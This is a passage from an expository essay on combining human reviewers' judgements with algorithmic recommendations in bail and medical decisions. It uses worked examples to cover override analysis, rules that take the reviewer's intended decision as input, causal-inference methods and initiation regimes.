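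An analyst can also use reviewers' reasons to set a different Λ for each kind of case and to identify reviewers who were pursuing an aim other than preventing offences. A short checklist of facts for every defendant would probably be more useful than a paragraph of justification, which a reviewer may write to defend a decision she has already made.

The log could also record the reviewer's initial decision, made before she sees the recommendation. This would show how often the algorithm changes her mind and supply outcomes for some people she initially wanted to detain. Suppose she initially wanted to detain 800 of the 7,000 people but released 200 of them after seeing the recommendation. If 90 of those 200 offended, their offence rate is 45%, against 19% for the other 6,200 people she released. Her initial decisions therefore contained information that was missing from the log.

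It may also be evidence about the 600 she went on to detain. If she held firm in the cases that worried her most, those people were at least as risky as the 200, and m is at least 270. The strict overrides then lost at most 60, and all the overrides together gained at least 340. This inference would be wrong if she held firm out of stubbornness, or if the algorithm persuaded her in the most dangerous cases.

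### The intended decision as evidence

An algorithm can use the reviewer's intended decision as one more fact about the case. Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, prove that the best rule of this kind does at least as well as both the reviewer and the best rule that uses only recorded facts. This is because rules of this kind include always copying the reviewer and always ignoring her.

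In one example, one fact is recorded and another is hidden, and each is present in half of all cases. The best decision depends on both. The reviewer bases her decision on the hidden fact but misreads it with probability ε.

| Chance of misreading the hidden fact | Reviewer alone | Best rule using the recorded fact | Best rule using the recorded fact and her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
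| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

When the reviewer always reads the hidden fact correctly, the algorithm can infer it from her decision and combine it with the recorded fact that she neglects. When she always misreads it, the algorithm can infer it equally well by assuming the opposite of what her decision suggests. If she misreads it between 30% and 70% of the time, her decision is too unreliable to change the best choice.

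The last row resembles the case of the reviewer who detained nervous people when only 5% of them would have offended. A rule could treat her wish to detain someone as a reason to release them. But this would work only until she noticed, because she could then say the opposite of what she meant.

The combined rule does better than a rule that uses only the recorded facts if, for some kind of record, the best decision depends on what the reviewer chose. It does better than the reviewer if, for some kind of record, people would have done better with the opposite of her decision.

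*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) builds on a result by Stensrud and colleagues (2024) about single decisions. It also cites Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), among others, on how people can use extra information to outperform an algorithm. Doctors can do this even if the algorithm learned from a large, perfectly run experiment, because they see and hear things that are missing from the experiment's data.

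A court can know that a better rule exists without knowing which rule it is. In the example log, the best rule detains the 600 people if m is above 300 and releases them if it is below, but m can't be determined from the log. An analyst needs other data or assumptions to choose between these rules. Wang and colleagues use proximal causal inference, which uses recorded variables as imperfect measurements of the hidden facts. In the usual version, one such variable must have no direct effect on the outcome, and another must not depend on the decision. Together they must vary enough with the hidden facts to stand in for them. Wang and colleagues report that Stensrud and Sarvet earlier used an instrumental variable.

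Another way is to combine an ordinary log with an experiment on similar people. Suppose the court released a random sample of the people whom the algorithm recommends releasing, whatever the reviewer thought, and 24.3% offended. That rate implies that about 1,700 of the 7,000 people in the log would have offended if all had been released. The reviewer released 1,280 of them, which leaves about 420 among the 600 she detained, so the court would know that it should follow her.

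This subtraction magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 people in the experiment, the estimate of m could be wrong by about 200 in either direction. If the court instead recorded the reviewer's intended decisions and then released a random 100 of the 600 people she meant to detain, the error would be about 50. Many courts would refuse to do this for serious charges, but a lender could more easily approve a random sample of the small loans its officers wanted to refuse.

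### Judgements that have no effect

A rule that uses the reviewer's intended decision works only if she keeps making one. Wang and colleagues state this requirement and note that it's already common practice in some applications. Laurendeau and colleagues are more doubtful that this will work when decisions are repeated. Someone who can't enforce her choice has little reason to state it or even think about it, and her answers may become less reliable after an algorithm has overruled her many times. They report that no trial has yet recorded people's preferences at each of several stages.

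One proposed solution is a class of rules called initiation regimes. The person decides as usual until the algorithm takes over, at a time that can differ between patients. The algorithm uses the patient's history and the person's intended decisions up to the switch, and after that nobody has to ask what the person would have done. The class includes leaving the person in charge throughout and using the algorithm from the start, so the best rule in it can't do worse than either.

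Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate this with chronic back pain. A doctor first chooses between a drug and a programme of self-care. Three months later, the algorithm chooses between exercise with manual therapy and a form of psychotherapy, taking into account what the doctor would recommend. A trial of 630 patients randomly assigned treatments at both stages but didn't record the doctors' recommendations. The researchers therefore consider adding data on 1,000 patients from the same population whose doctors chose freely. If the two groups came from different populations, the combined data could lead the researchers to choose the wrong rule.

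Initiation regimes suit hospitals, where doctors make a series of decisions about each patient. A bail court often makes one main decision, with no later stage at which to hand over. In a random share of cases, the court could make the reviewer's first judgement final before she sees any recommendation. This would give her a reason to take her first judgement seriously and would show how she decides without the algorithm, although the outcomes for people she detained would still be missing.
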